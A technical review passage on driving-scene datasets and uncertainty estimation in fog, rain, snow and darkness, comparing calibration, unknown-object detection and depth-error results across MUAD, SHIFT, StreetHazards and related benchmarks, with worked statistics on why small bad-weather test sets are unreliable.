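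Much of the recent growth is in synthetic images. Panwar and colleagues released about 133,000 rendered frames in 2026, each in three densities of fog. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) introduces DriveWeather, a set of driving scenes with seven artificial weather conditions at five strengths. The conditions include dense fog, glare and droplets on the lens, but not snow or night.

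### Why such images are scarce

A team that wants to record driving in fog has to wait for it, reach it before it lifts and, if it wants a clear picture for comparison, drive the route again in good weather. Brödermann and colleagues recorded from November 2022 to July 2023 to collect their 2,500 labelled images.

Some teams avoid bad weather on purpose. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report that they did not record in heavy rain or snow because they thought such conditions needed specialised methods and datasets. They also recorded only in spring, summer and autumn.

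Dataset makers also typically discard noisy images and outliers before labelling, according to Franchi and colleagues. Image counts suggest that something similar happened with BDD100K. Yu and colleagues describe about half of their videos as night-time and say that they chose the 10,000 segmentation clips at random. A random choice would have produced several thousand night images, but Sakaridis and colleagues looked through the set and found 345. Neither paper explains the gap, but it is far too large to be chance, so some step must have favoured daylight images.

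Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly to include varied weather and rare objects. The dataset's 19.4% share of rain therefore doesn't indicate how often it rains in Boston or Singapore.

Labelling driving images is slow, especially when they show bad weather. A finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than 1.5 hours on average. Sakaridis and colleagues needed 3.3 hours for each bad-weather image, or about 13,000 hours in total, and Brödermann and colleagues needed 4.6 hours for each image in MUSES. Part of the increase comes from a second round of labelling, in which annotators compare the image with a clear picture of the same place. This round took half of the time in MUSES, so the first round took 2.3 hours, still more than the Cityscapes average.

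Annotators need a second round of labelling for bad-weather images because they often can't tell what those images show. Even in fair weather, two annotators agreed on only 96% of pixels when Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labelled twice. BDD100K used the same labelling procedure for all weather, so Sakaridis and colleagues consider its bad-weather labels unreliable.

Annotators usually leave unclear pixels unlabelled, and researchers ignore those pixels in training and testing. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it makes the evaluation of uncertainty worse. A network's uncertainty should be highest on the pixels that people can't identify, yet a network that labels them with full confidence receives no penalty.

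Unknown objects, such as moose on the road, are scarce simply because recording cars rarely encounter them. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many boxes as the rarest. The dataset has 1.4 million boxes in total, so the rarest class has at most about 140. An object that stays in view for a whole scene gets 40 boxes, so those 140 could come from as few as four objects.

Benchmarks leave many of the rare objects in a dataset out of scoring. Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes but excluded the rarest from evaluation, leaving 19. ACDC uses the same 19 and ignores objects of all other classes, so a network could label such an object "road" without affecting its score.

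### Why size alone does not settle the matter

WeatherProof, a segmentation dataset described in *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), has over 174,000 images, paired so that each scene appears in both clear and bad weather. Its ten classes include tree, stone, three kinds of terrain and sky, but no vehicles or people, so researchers can't use it to test whether a network recognises a pedestrian in rain.

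Image counts also overstate how much variety a dataset contains. The 7,760 rainy moments in nuScenes were sampled half a second apart from about 194 scenes. All 1,000 scenes come from 84 drives, so there must be fewer separate rainy days than rainy scenes. Gohari and colleagues recorded over 1.2 million frames but labelled only 750.

More seriously, the images in many datasets differ in location as well as weather. If researchers train a network in one city and test it on fog images from another, accuracy drops because of the new buildings, road markings and cameras as well as the fog. Franchi and colleagues raise this objection to several bad-weather datasets.

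The results of Gohari and colleagues indicate how large the effect of place can be. They tested YOLOv8, a fast object detector trained on everyday photographs, with 30 images for each combination of route and condition. These are its mean average precision scores in per cent:

| Route | Direct sunlight | Fog | Rain | Snow | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 29.7 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 37.2 |
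| Highway | 34.9 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 12.9 |
| Residential | 27.0 | 26.4 | 44.8 | 35.0 | 23.7 |
| Rural | 48.8 | 53.1 | 44.3 | 47.7 | 28.2 |

Someone who photographed fog on the rural route and sunshine on the residential one would find the detector 26 points better in fog. With fog on the highway and sunshine on the rural route, it would be 32 points worse. Averaged over the four routes, the detector scores 33.2 in fog and 35.1 in direct sunlight, a difference of only 2 points. (Direct sunlight is itself difficult because of glare. In ordinary daylight on the campus route, the detector scored 41.7.)

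ACDC allows a cleaner comparison because it includes clear photographs of the same routes. After training on Cityscapes, DeepLabv2, an older segmentation network, had an mIoU of 51.7% on the clear photographs and 38.0% in bad weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained the same design on 800 clear images from their own recordings, it reached 62.5% on the clear photographs. About 11 points of the Cityscapes-trained network's shortfall are therefore unrelated to weather, and about 14 appear when the weather changes. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the 11 points mainly to the different camera, since German and Swiss streets look alike.

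Even in this comparison, the camera position varied. It was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in clear weather and at night, so the 14 points include any effect of the glass.

The severity of real weather is also unknown. Panwar and colleagues note that a team can record how dense the fog was but can't choose it, and they list the fog in Foggy Driving, Seeing Through Fog and ACDC as uncalibrated. "Fog" could mean a visibility of 600 m or 50 m, so two methods tested on different fog datasets can't be compared without knowing the visibility in each. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches where the bad weather was intense, so their images can't be used to find the fog density at which a network starts to fail.

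Few datasets combine bad weather with unknown objects. Of the table's datasets of real photographs, only RoadObstacle21, RoadAnomaly21 and BDD Anomaly do, and only BDD Anomaly includes fog. Because it reuses labelled BDD100K images, it can contain at most 23 foggy images. Real photographs therefore provide almost no evidence of whether a network can tell an unknown animal in fog from the fog.

### Effects on training

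Training minimises the average loss over all images, so a rare condition has little influence on the result. If 23 of 10,000 training images show fog, increasing the error rate in fog from 5% to 50% raises the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A slight improvement on clear images can outweigh that increase.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of a training set's composition at constant size. They trained an object detector on three sets of 30,000 images and scored it by average precision:

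| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Night, dawn and dusk | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

Training on the mixture instead of day-only images lowered the detector's score by 1.1 points by day and raised it by 2.4 points at other times. The detector trained on the mixture still did worse at night than by day, which is consistent with darkness also removing information.

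A small number of suitable images can help a lot on average. With only 100 labelled bad-weather images from ACDC, DeepLabv2 reached an mIoU of 47.1% in bad weather, compared with 38.0% after training on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. With all 1,600 ACDC training images, it reached 55.3%. The clear-weather comparison shows that some of this gain comes from training on images from the same camera as the test images.

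The differences between classes matter more to a planner than the average score. With the 100 images, the score for sky rose from 44.2% to 87.7% and the score for road from 71.9% to 84.4%, but the score for people on foot fell slightly, from 43.1% to 42.5%, and the score for riders fell from 22.1% to 16.5%. A likely reason is that almost every image shows sky and road, while the public ACDC images contain an average of only 1.2 people each. One hundred of them would show about 120 people, compared with roughly 20,000 in the Cityscapes training images.

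Gohari and colleagues used SAM3, a large pretrained network, to label their remaining images instead of labelling them by hand. Training YOLOv8 on these labels raised its average score from 34.2% to 50.2%. The training images come from the same recordings as the test images, so part of the gain may come from training on the same streets. SAM3 also can't label objects it fails to detect, and it scored only 26.8% on the highway in darkness, where good labels would be most valuable.

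### Effects on testing

Small test sets cause a separate problem, because the difference between two methods may be due to chance. Suppose a test set has 40 foggy images, as many as Foggy Zurich's, with one pedestrian in each. If method A finds 30 of the pedestrians (75%) and method B finds 34 (85%), a paper might well report this as a clear improvement.

The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For method A, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or 13 points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between 62% and 88%. The margin would be 8 points with the 101 images of Foggy Driving and 3 points with 1,000 images.

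Both methods saw the same images, so a fairer test counts only the pedestrians on which they disagree. Suppose B alone finds six and A alone finds two. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. Eight tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 in 74 of 256 cases, or 29%, so the apparent improvement is weak evidence that B is better. On 500 images with the same proportions, the split would be 75 to 25, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in a million tests.

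Segmentation tests have this problem too, even though 40 images contain some 80 million pixels, because errors within an image are correlated. A network that misses a pedestrian, for example, usually gets most of her pixels wrong together. If the errors of two pixels in the same image have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *N* large images give about as much information about accuracy as *N*/*ρ* independent pixels. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 80 million pixels are equivalent to about 400 independent ones.

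A dataset can contain far fewer pedestrians than its number of images suggests. Gohari and colleagues' 750 images contain 3,169 labelled objects, of which 17.7% are people. That makes about 22 people for each combination of route and condition, so missing one pedestrian lowers the detection rate by 4 or 5 points. On the rural route, the detection rate was 4 points higher in fog than in sunshine, which could easily be chance.

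A small test also can't show that failures are rare. If a method found all 40 pedestrians, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%, because a method with that miss rate has a 5% chance of finding all 40 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that its miss rate in fog is below 0.1%, the method would have to detect about 3,000 independent pedestrians in fog without a miss.

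## Experiments on rendered scenes: segmentation and unknown objects

Researchers can use a graphics engine to render thousands of foggy streets containing unknown objects, a combination almost absent from real photographs. The engine also labels every pixel exactly, because the labels come from the same scene description as the image. This lets researchers check a network's confidence even on the pixels that human annotators leave blank in fog.

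### The MUAD dataset

MUAD (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving), the dataset by Franchi and colleagues, contains 10,413 rendered images: 3,420 for training, 492 for validation and 6,501 for testing. The training and validation images show only clear weather and leave out nine classes: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and rubbish bags. Six test subsets cover clear, moderately bad and severe weather, each with and without these unknown objects. The segmentation results exclude a seventh subset of 102 clear-weather images with the sun overhead.

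Animals appear in only 603 images of the dataset, compared with 2,816 for bicycles, 2,615 for motorcycles and 2,240 for trains. The scores for unknown objects therefore depend mostly on how networks handle ordinary vehicles that were missing from their training, and less on how they handle animals.

The engine simulates how light travels through the scene to the camera sensor. Ozone and humidity affect the colour of the sky, raindrops have sizes and speeds taken from measurements of real rain, and fog is modelled as a volume that scatters light. Franchi and colleagues cite a study that found their images more realistic than those of SYNTHIA, an older rendered dataset. Anyverse, the company that published the study, employs a member of Franchi's team.

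MUAD reports finding no standard way to measure how bad the weather is for driving, so the number of raindrops and snowflakes and the density of the fog were chosen by eye. Its "severe" fog has no stated visibility in metres, so nobody can match a result to real fog with a visibility of, say, 100 m. Each bad-weather subset also mixes fog, rain and snow, so nobody can tell from its scores which of them made performance worse. Comparisons between subsets don't measure the effect of darkness either, since a third of the images in every subset are night scenes.

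MUAD's subsets all come from the same engine and the same kind of virtual streets, which avoids the differences in place and camera that distort comparisons between real photographs. A large drop in performance between subsets must therefore be mostly due to the weather. However, the subsets differ in size and the engine places the camera at random, so the comparison is still between averages over different views. Panwar and colleagues' fog dataset allows a stricter comparison because it shows each frame in several fog densities.

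Simulation alone cannot establish how large the same drop would be on a real road. A network that Franchi and colleagues trained on MUAD reached an mIoU of only 17% on the fair-weather photographs of Cityscapes, so rendered and real images differ considerably even without fog.

### Accuracy and calibration in bad weather

Franchi and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ (2018) and SegFormer-B0 (2021). DeepLabV3+ is a convolutional network, which builds up its description of the image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SegFormer-B0 is a small transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the image. Neither uses the large pretrained encoders that have since become common, so these 2022 results may not hold for current networks.

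These are the results for DeepLabV3+ with ordinary softmax confidence. AUROC and FPR95 refer to the search for unknown objects:

| Test subset | Images | mIoU | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 551 | 68.9% | 0.014 | – | – |
| Moderate weather | 605 | 38.8% | 0.324 | – | – |
| Severe weather | 602 | 22.5% | 0.457 | – | – |
| Clear, unknown objects | 1,668 | 57.3% | 0.061 | 0.86 | 39% |
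| Moderate, unknown objects | 1,552 | 31.8% | 0.308 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Severe, unknown objects | 1,421 | 18.9% | 0.436 | 0.60 | 75% |

Confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 1.4 percentage points in clear weather without unknown objects, and by 46 points in severe weather. The network is almost certainly overconfident in severe weather, given its mIoU of 22.5%, although ECE alone doesn't show the direction of the gap. If so, at most 54% of the pixels are classified correctly, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images would hardly help, since the network is already well calibrated on them.

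Unknown objects degrade the results much less than bad weather does. In clear scenes they lower mIoU by 12 points and raise ECE to 0.061, probably because the network must assign their pixels to a known class. In bad weather, ECE is slightly lower with unknown objects than without them. The objects can hardly have improved calibration, so differences of about 0.02 between subsets may just reflect the different streets they contain.

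### Why weather hides unknown objects

AUROC for detecting unknown-object pixels drops from 0.86 in clear weather to 0.60 in severe weather, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In severe weather, the threshold that detects 95% of these pixels also flags three quarters of the other pixels.

The drop can occur even if the uncertainty on the unknown object rises. Suppose that on a clear day a network's uncertainty is 0.01 for the sky, 0.02 for the road, 0.05 for a building, 0.4 for the edge of a kerb and 0.35 for a moose. The moose ranks above three of the four ordinary pixels. In fog, the values might be 0.25 for the sky, 0.3 for the road, 0.45 for the building, 0.5 for the kerb and 0.4 for the moose. The uncertainty on the moose has risen, but the moose now ranks above only two of the four ordinary pixels because their uncertainty has risen more.

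The size of the change is easier to picture if the scores of ordinary and unknown pixels follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation *s*. If their averages differ by *D*, then

AUROC = Φ(*D* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.86 corresponds to averages 1.5 standard deviations apart, and one of 0.60 to averages only 0.4 apart.

Fog can also hide the object. If a moose's outline fades into the fog, the network may label its pixels "building" or "vegetation" as confidently as it labels the pixels around them. This can lower AUROC, but so can a rise in uncertainty on ordinary pixels, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which occurred. Training on foggy images could fix only the rise in uncertainty on ordinary pixels.

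Bad weather makes networks both doubtful about everything and badly overconfident when their confidence falls less than their accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 45% while average confidence falls from 96% to 90%, average doubt rises from 4% to 10%. That rise can upset the ranking, but confidence still exceeds accuracy by 45 points.

### Dropout, ensembles and the choice of network

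Franchi and colleagues also tested MC dropout and deep ensembles with both networks. The ECE columns below are for images without unknown objects, and the AUROC columns for images with them:

| Network and method | ECE, moderate | ECE, severe | AUROC, clear | AUROC, moderate | AUROC, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, softmax | 0.324 | 0.457 | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
| DeepLabV3+, MC dropout | 0.259 | 0.385 | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.686 |
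| DeepLabV3+, ensemble | 0.244 | 0.450 | 0.871 | 0.654 | 0.610 |
| SegFormer, softmax | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.656 |
| SegFormer, MC dropout | 0.076 | 0.159 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.697 |
| SegFormer, ensemble | 0.084 | 0.317 | 0.884 | 0.693 | 0.594 |

For each network, the ensemble finds unknown objects best in clear weather, and MC dropout finds them best in moderate and severe weather. A car maker who chose a method by its results on clear images would therefore have chosen the wrong one for fog. In severe weather the ensemble of SegFormers does worse than a single SegFormer, with an AUROC of 0.594 compared with 0.656.

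A possible reason is that ensemble members learn from the same clear images and may make the same confident mistakes in fog. MC dropout alters the network on each run, so a label based on weak evidence may change between runs. SegFormer's mIoU in severe weather was lower with MC dropout (26.6%) than without it (30.0%), so the benefit doesn't come simply from better segmentation.

The choice of network affected calibration more than the choice of uncertainty method did. In moderate weather, the best method for DeepLabV3+ lowered its ECE from 0.324 to 0.244, while replacing DeepLabV3+ with an ordinary SegFormer lowered it to 0.100. Both networks had an mIoU of about 69% and an ECE of about 0.014 in clear weather, so their clear-weather scores did not indicate this difference.

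The tables give one figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs. MC dropout leads in bad weather with both networks and at both severities, which makes pure chance less likely, but these four comparisons involve only two network designs. Its lead of 0.025 with SegFormer in moderate weather might disappear with retraining.

The ECE of 0.6564 published for the single SegFormer in severe weather with unknown objects is probably a mistake. It is identical to the AUROC beside it and far above the 0.240 without unknown objects. The segmentation results, including this value, are the same in Franchi and colleagues' preprint and in the version published at the British Machine Vision Conference. The SegFormer ensemble has a similar coincidence, an ECE of 0.3167 beside an mIoU of 31.67%, but that ECE may be correct, since the same ensemble has an ECE of 0.331 on the severe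 images with unknown objects.

MUAD also has labels for depth and object detection, and both tasks became less accurate in its bad weather.

### One condition at a time

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) separates the conditions that MUAD mixes. It contains 2.5 million labelled frames from eight virtual locations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The weather and time of day stay the same throughout each of 4,250 sequences and change gradually in another 600, for example from clear to foggy and back.

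They trained a segmentation network only on clear daytime scenes and tested it in other conditions. They also measured ECE for ordinary softmax, MC dropout and a deep ensemble. All figures are percentages:

| Condition | mIoU | ECE, softmax | ECE, MC dropout | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 32.6 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
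| Fog | 62.4 | 48.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 43.7 | 27.2 | 18.7 |
| Night | 42.8 | 64.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 |

Night was the hardest condition by every measure. MC dropout and the ensemble greatly reduced ECE in rain but left it at 37 or more at night. Rain caused more segmentation errors than fog, yet both methods were better calibrated in rain than in fog. We therefore can't infer how badly calibrated the confidence will be in some kind of weather from how much accuracy falls.

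Ensembles helped much more here than in MUAD, where an ensemble barely changed DeepLabV3+'s ECE in severe weather. The two experiments differ in networks, training images and severity of weather, and either could be closer to what happens on a road. The only result they share is that networks trained on clear days become less well calibrated in bad weather, whichever of the three methods is used to estimate confidence.

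Some of the softmax figures are hard to reconcile with the mIoU. A network with an mIoU of 79% usually labels more than 90% of pixels correctly, so its average confidence can't be 33 points too high. If both figures for partly cloudy scenes come from the same network, its confidence must be far too low there, or the ECE calculation used something other than the highest class probability.

The calibration test used fixed conditions. Sun and colleagues used the gradual changes to study test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself during the drive. They used TENT, which changes the network slightly after every image to lower the entropy of its outputs. Segmentation improved in the new conditions, but the network got worse on clear days and did not recover when the weather cleared.

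Adaptation of this kind could also make an uncertainty estimate unreliable, because lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the labels are right. Sun and colleagues measured only segmentation accuracy in this experiment, so the effect on calibration remains open. A simpler test on their gradual sequences would check whether an unchanged network's uncertainty rises steadily as the fog thickens.

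### StreetHazards

MUAD's unknown objects come from nine classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced the StreetHazards dataset, which places 250 different object models in CARLA's streets, including moose, kangaroos, bathtubs, helicopters and pirate ships. Its 5,125 training images come from three virtual towns and contain 12 known classes. The 1,500 test images come from two other towns, so the buildings and streets are new to the network, as are the unknown objects.

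Rendering the unknown object together with the street avoids the mismatched edges, lighting and orientation that often result from pasting a photograph of an object into a scene. Pasting would have been easier, but a detector could then find the editing instead of the unknown object. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the sizes and positions of their rendered objects may still be unrealistic. An animal several times its natural size covers more pixels and may be easier to find than a real one.

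The maximum logit performed best, with an AUROC of 89.3% and an FPR95 of 26.5%, compared with 87.7% and 33.7% for the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the difference arises at the borders between known classes. The maximum softmax probability drops there, but the maximum logit can stay about the same as one class takes over from the other, which avoids a false alarm.

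MC dropout did poorly in this test, with an AUROC of 69.9% and an FPR95 of 79.4%. The score was the variance of the class probabilities across runs, which does not capture uncertainty common to all runs. "MC dropout" can therefore refer to quite different detectors, depending on which score researchers compute from the runs.

Even the maximum logit had an AUPR of only 10.6%, because unknown objects cover a small part of each image.

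Sources disagree about the weather in StreetHazards. Franchi and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists no fog, rain, snow or night for it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe changing times of day, cloud and rain. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) also mentions different weather and daytime settings. The published results don't separate these conditions, so they can't show whether rain makes unknown objects harder to find.

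Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring method would partly hide such an effect anyway. To save memory, they computed AUROC and FPR95 separately for each image and then averaged the results. If rain added 0.3 to the uncertainty of every pixel in an image, the order of those pixels would stay the same, so the average AUROC would too. A car with a fixed threshold would still raise many more alarms in the rain, and scores computed over all images together would reflect this. To avoid these alarms, the car could compare each pixel with the rest of its own image, as the per-image scores do, but this would fail wherever the weather affects parts of an image unequally, as fog does.

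### Later tests on MUAD

More recent work has repeated the clear-weather part of the MUAD experiment more carefully. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, compared seven methods on a UNet, another type of convolutional segmentation network. They averaged the results over three training runs. Each ensemble has four members, but the last four methods in the table share weights or computation between members to reduce the cost. All figures are percentages:

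| Method | mIoU | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6 | 0.5 | 81.3 | 57.2 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 68.8 | 1.5 | 83.2 | 49.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9 | 1.6 | 84.0 | 51.4 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9 | 1.9 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| MIMO | 71.0 | 0.4 | 80.1 | 59.3 |
| Masksembles | 67.6 | 2.1 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9 | 2.7 | 83.4 | 48.0 |

The AUROC values are within four points of one another. In Franchi and colleagues' experiment, moderate weather alone lowered DeepLabV3+'s AUROC by 23 points. The experiments use different networks and divide classes into known and unknown differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that weather matters far more than the choice among these methods.

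The three methods with the fewest false alarms at the 95% threshold (FPR95) are also the three that segment worst. A developer who chose by FPR95 would pick BatchEnsemble and lose 10 points of mIoU compared with the deep ensemble. Lafage and colleagues also found that a network's scores reach their best values at different points in training, so the choice of when to stop can favour accuracy over uncertainty estimation, or the reverse.

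The deep ensemble was less well calibrated than a single network, which Lafage and colleagues attribute to the random alterations of the training images. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that MC dropout also slightly worsened the calibration of a network built on the pretrained SAM2, raising ECE from 0.95% to 1.30% on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. However, MC dropout also raised the share of wrong pixels with high uncertainty from 76% to 80%, which made the network's confidence more useful for finding mistakes.

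Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, tried to match ensembles and MC dropout with a single pass through one network. Their method uses the feature vector *h* of each pixel and first finds the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary around their average *μ*. It then calculates how much of a new pixel's deviation from the average lies in those directions:

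*r* = ‖*P*(*h* − *μ*)‖ / ‖*h* − *μ*‖

Here *P* projects a vector onto the main directions, and the double bars denote length. If the deviation has a length of 4 along the main directions and 3 at right angles to them, its total length is 5 and *r* is 0.8. A low *r* indicates that the pixel differs from the average in an unusual way.

Some unknown objects still have features that lie mostly in familiar directions. The method therefore adds a second quantity, *E* = log Σ exp(*zⱼ*), which is the energy score with its sign reversed and is low when all logits are small. It measures how many standard deviations each quantity falls below its average on familiar images, then adds the two results with weights of 0.6 for *r* and 0.4 for *E*. A higher score means the pixel is more likely to be unknown. For example, a pixel whose *r* is two standard deviations below average and whose *E* is one below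 gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

On a small version of MUAD, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for *r* alone, 0.817 for *E* alone and 0.812 for the entropy of an ensemble. But the ensemble gave fewer false alarms at a threshold that caught 98% of the unknown-object pixels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that difficult pixels of known classes can have unusual energy values, so many of them cross a threshold low enough to catch the last few unknown ones. For a car that must miss almost nothing, the ensemble's fewer false alarms at 98% could matter more than the combined score's higher AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

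Lafage and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both left out MUAD's bad-weather images, on which the 2022 methods failed. Zhang and colleagues did so to study unknown objects without the influence of extreme weather and lighting. As a partial substitute, they divided their images by brightness and contrast, and the combined score had a higher AUROC than the ensemble in all four groups, including the low-contrast one. But low contrast across a whole image doesn't represent fog well, because fog affects distant objects far more than near ones.

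## Experiments on depth estimation and object detection

Fog hides distant things first, so a depth network's uncertainty about them should increase as the fog thickens. Franchi and colleagues tested depth estimation on the same rendered MUAD scenes they used for segmentation. They trained NeWCRFs, at the time one of the most accurate depth networks on KITTI, only on clear-weather images. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: a variance output, an ensemble of three networks with such outputs, MC dropout with eight passes, and SLURP, in which a second network predicts the errors of the first.

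These are the results on images without unknown objects. AUSE here refers to RMSE, and lower is better for both:

| Method | RMSE, clear | RMSE, moderate | RMSE, severe | AUSE, clear | AUSE, moderate | AUSE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 3.36 m | 5.01 m | 6.99 m | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 3.20 m | 4.89 m | 7.50 m | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| MC dropout | 3.21 m | 4.58 m | 6.28 m | 0.63 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
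| Variance output | 3.23 m | 4.86 m | 7.68 m | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| SLURP | 3.36 m | 5.01 m | 6.99 m | 0.47 | 1.17 | 1.71 |

The unmodified network's error doubles between clear and severe weather, and the ensemble's AUSE quadruples. But AUSE is in metres, so it tends to grow with the errors even if the uncertainty ranks them as well as before. AUSE and AURG add up to the gap between a random order and a perfect one, so dividing AURG by that sum shows how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. The published scores give these shares:

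| Method | Clear | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| MC dropout | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| Variance output | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| SLURP | 84% | 71% | 69% |

By this measure, the ranking gets somewhat worse in bad weather but remains useful. The variance output matches the three-network ensemble in clear weather but falls 9 points behind it in severe weather, so tests on clear images alone would not show the ensemble's advantage.

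The ensemble gives the best uncertainty estimates but not the most accurate distance estimates. In severe weather, its RMSE is half a metre higher than the unmodified network's, while MC dropout's is 0.7 m lower.

Unknown objects affect depth estimation much less than weather does. In clear scenes they raise the unmodified network's RMSE only from 3.36 to 3.62 m, presumably because a network can estimate the distance to a moose without recognizing it.

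Franchi and colleagues also trained a different network, DIFFNet, on pairs of images taken side by side instead of measured distances. Its RMSE rose from 5.6 m in clear weather to 10.5 m in moderate weather and 15.6 m in severe weather. They did not test uncertainty estimates for it.

AUSE and AURG compare pixels within an image, so these results can't show whether the predicted *σ* grows when fog arrives.

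### Errors in metres and errors in proportion

When error is measured as a share of the true distance, AURG in moderate weather is slightly negative for all four methods, between −0.004 and −0.015, so their uncertainty ranks pixels by error a little worse than chance. It is also negative for all four in severe weather. For RMSE, by contrast, AURG is clearly positive, at 2.6 to 3.2 in moderate weather and 3.5 to 4.6 in severe weather.

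As mentioned earlier, this can happen if the uncertainty mostly follows distance. Suppose an image has five pixels with these errors, and the network's *σ* is simply a tenth of the distance:

| True distance | Error | Relative error | Predicted *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m | 40% | 0.5 m |
| 10 m | 1.5 m | 15% | 1 m |
| 20 m | 2 m | 10% | 2 m |
| 40 m | 4 m | 10% | 4 m |
| 80 m | 6 m | 7.5% | 8 m |

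Removing the pixel with the highest *σ* lowers the average error from 3.1 to 2.4 m, and removing the next one lowers it to 1.8 m. But the average relative error rises from 16.5% to 18.8% and then 21.7%, because the remaining pixels are the near ones. The pixel at 5 m has the lowest *σ*, although a 2 m error there could cause a collision.

In this example, *σ* contains no information beyond the distance. A simple check on any depth method is to use its estimated distance as the uncertainty and compare the scores. Franchi and colleagues' tables don't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the good AURG for RMSE comes from distance alone.

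AURG for relative error is negative for every method except SLURP even on MUAD's clear images with the sun overhead, so bad weather is not the only cause of the negative scores.

A few pixels can also dominate relative error. In moderate weather, adding unknown objects raises the unmodified network's average relative error from 15% to 264%, while its RMSE hardly changes. Franchi and colleagues do not explain this, but pixels with a true distance close to zero could produce it. An error of 4 m at a distance of 2 cm is a relative error of 20,000%. If 1% of the pixels had errors this large, they would add 200 percentage points to the average. On these images, AURG for relative error becomes positive for three of the four methods.

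### Depth Anything V2

The variance output looks better in a comparison on a newer network. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) fine-tuned DepthAnythingV2 with several uncertainty methods (an earlier table gives their running times). The network's developers had originally used only synthetic labelled images, because measured distances in photographs contain errors and miss fine detail. To cover more of the real world, they also trained it on a larger network's distance estimates for a vast number of photographs.

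One of the methods, learned confidence, resembles the variance output. The network outputs a confidence *C* for each pixel and minimises

*C* · *L* − 0.2 log *C*

where *L* is the ordinary depth loss. A low *C* reduces the cost of an error, and the second term keeps the network from lowering *C* everywhere. For a given loss, the best choice is *C* = 0.2/*L*, so confidence should be low where errors are usually large.

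Landgraf and colleagues counted a pixel as accurate if the estimated and true distances differed by less than a factor of 1.25, and as uncertain if its uncertainty exceeded the median for its image. These are the results for the smallest network on 500 street photographs from Cityscapes:

| Method | RMSE | Accurate pixels | Certain pixels that are accurate | Inaccurate pixels that are uncertain |
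|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 7.1 m | 70% | – | – |
| Variance output | 7.7 m | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| Sub-ensemble | 7.7 m | 68% | 66% | 65% |
| Learned confidence | 7.5 m | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| MC dropout | 8.5 m | 42% | 33% | 53% |
| Flipped images | 6.5 m | 58% | 34% | 42% |

Random uncertainty estimates would score about 50% in the last column. MC dropout is barely better than that, and flipping the image is worse. One of the flipped copies is upside down, so disagreement between the copies may reflect the network's difficulty with upside-down streets more than its errors on upright ones.

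The columns aren't quite consistent. With the variance output, 31% of the certain pixels are inaccurate. These certain but inaccurate pixels are about 15% of all pixels and 29% of the inaccurate ones, so about 52% of all pixels would have to be inaccurate, while the accuracy column implies 33%. The other rows have similar gaps. A likely reason is that the uncertainty scores count pixels without a measured distance, such as sky, as inaccurate. If so, a method can improve its score by assigning high uncertainty to the sky.

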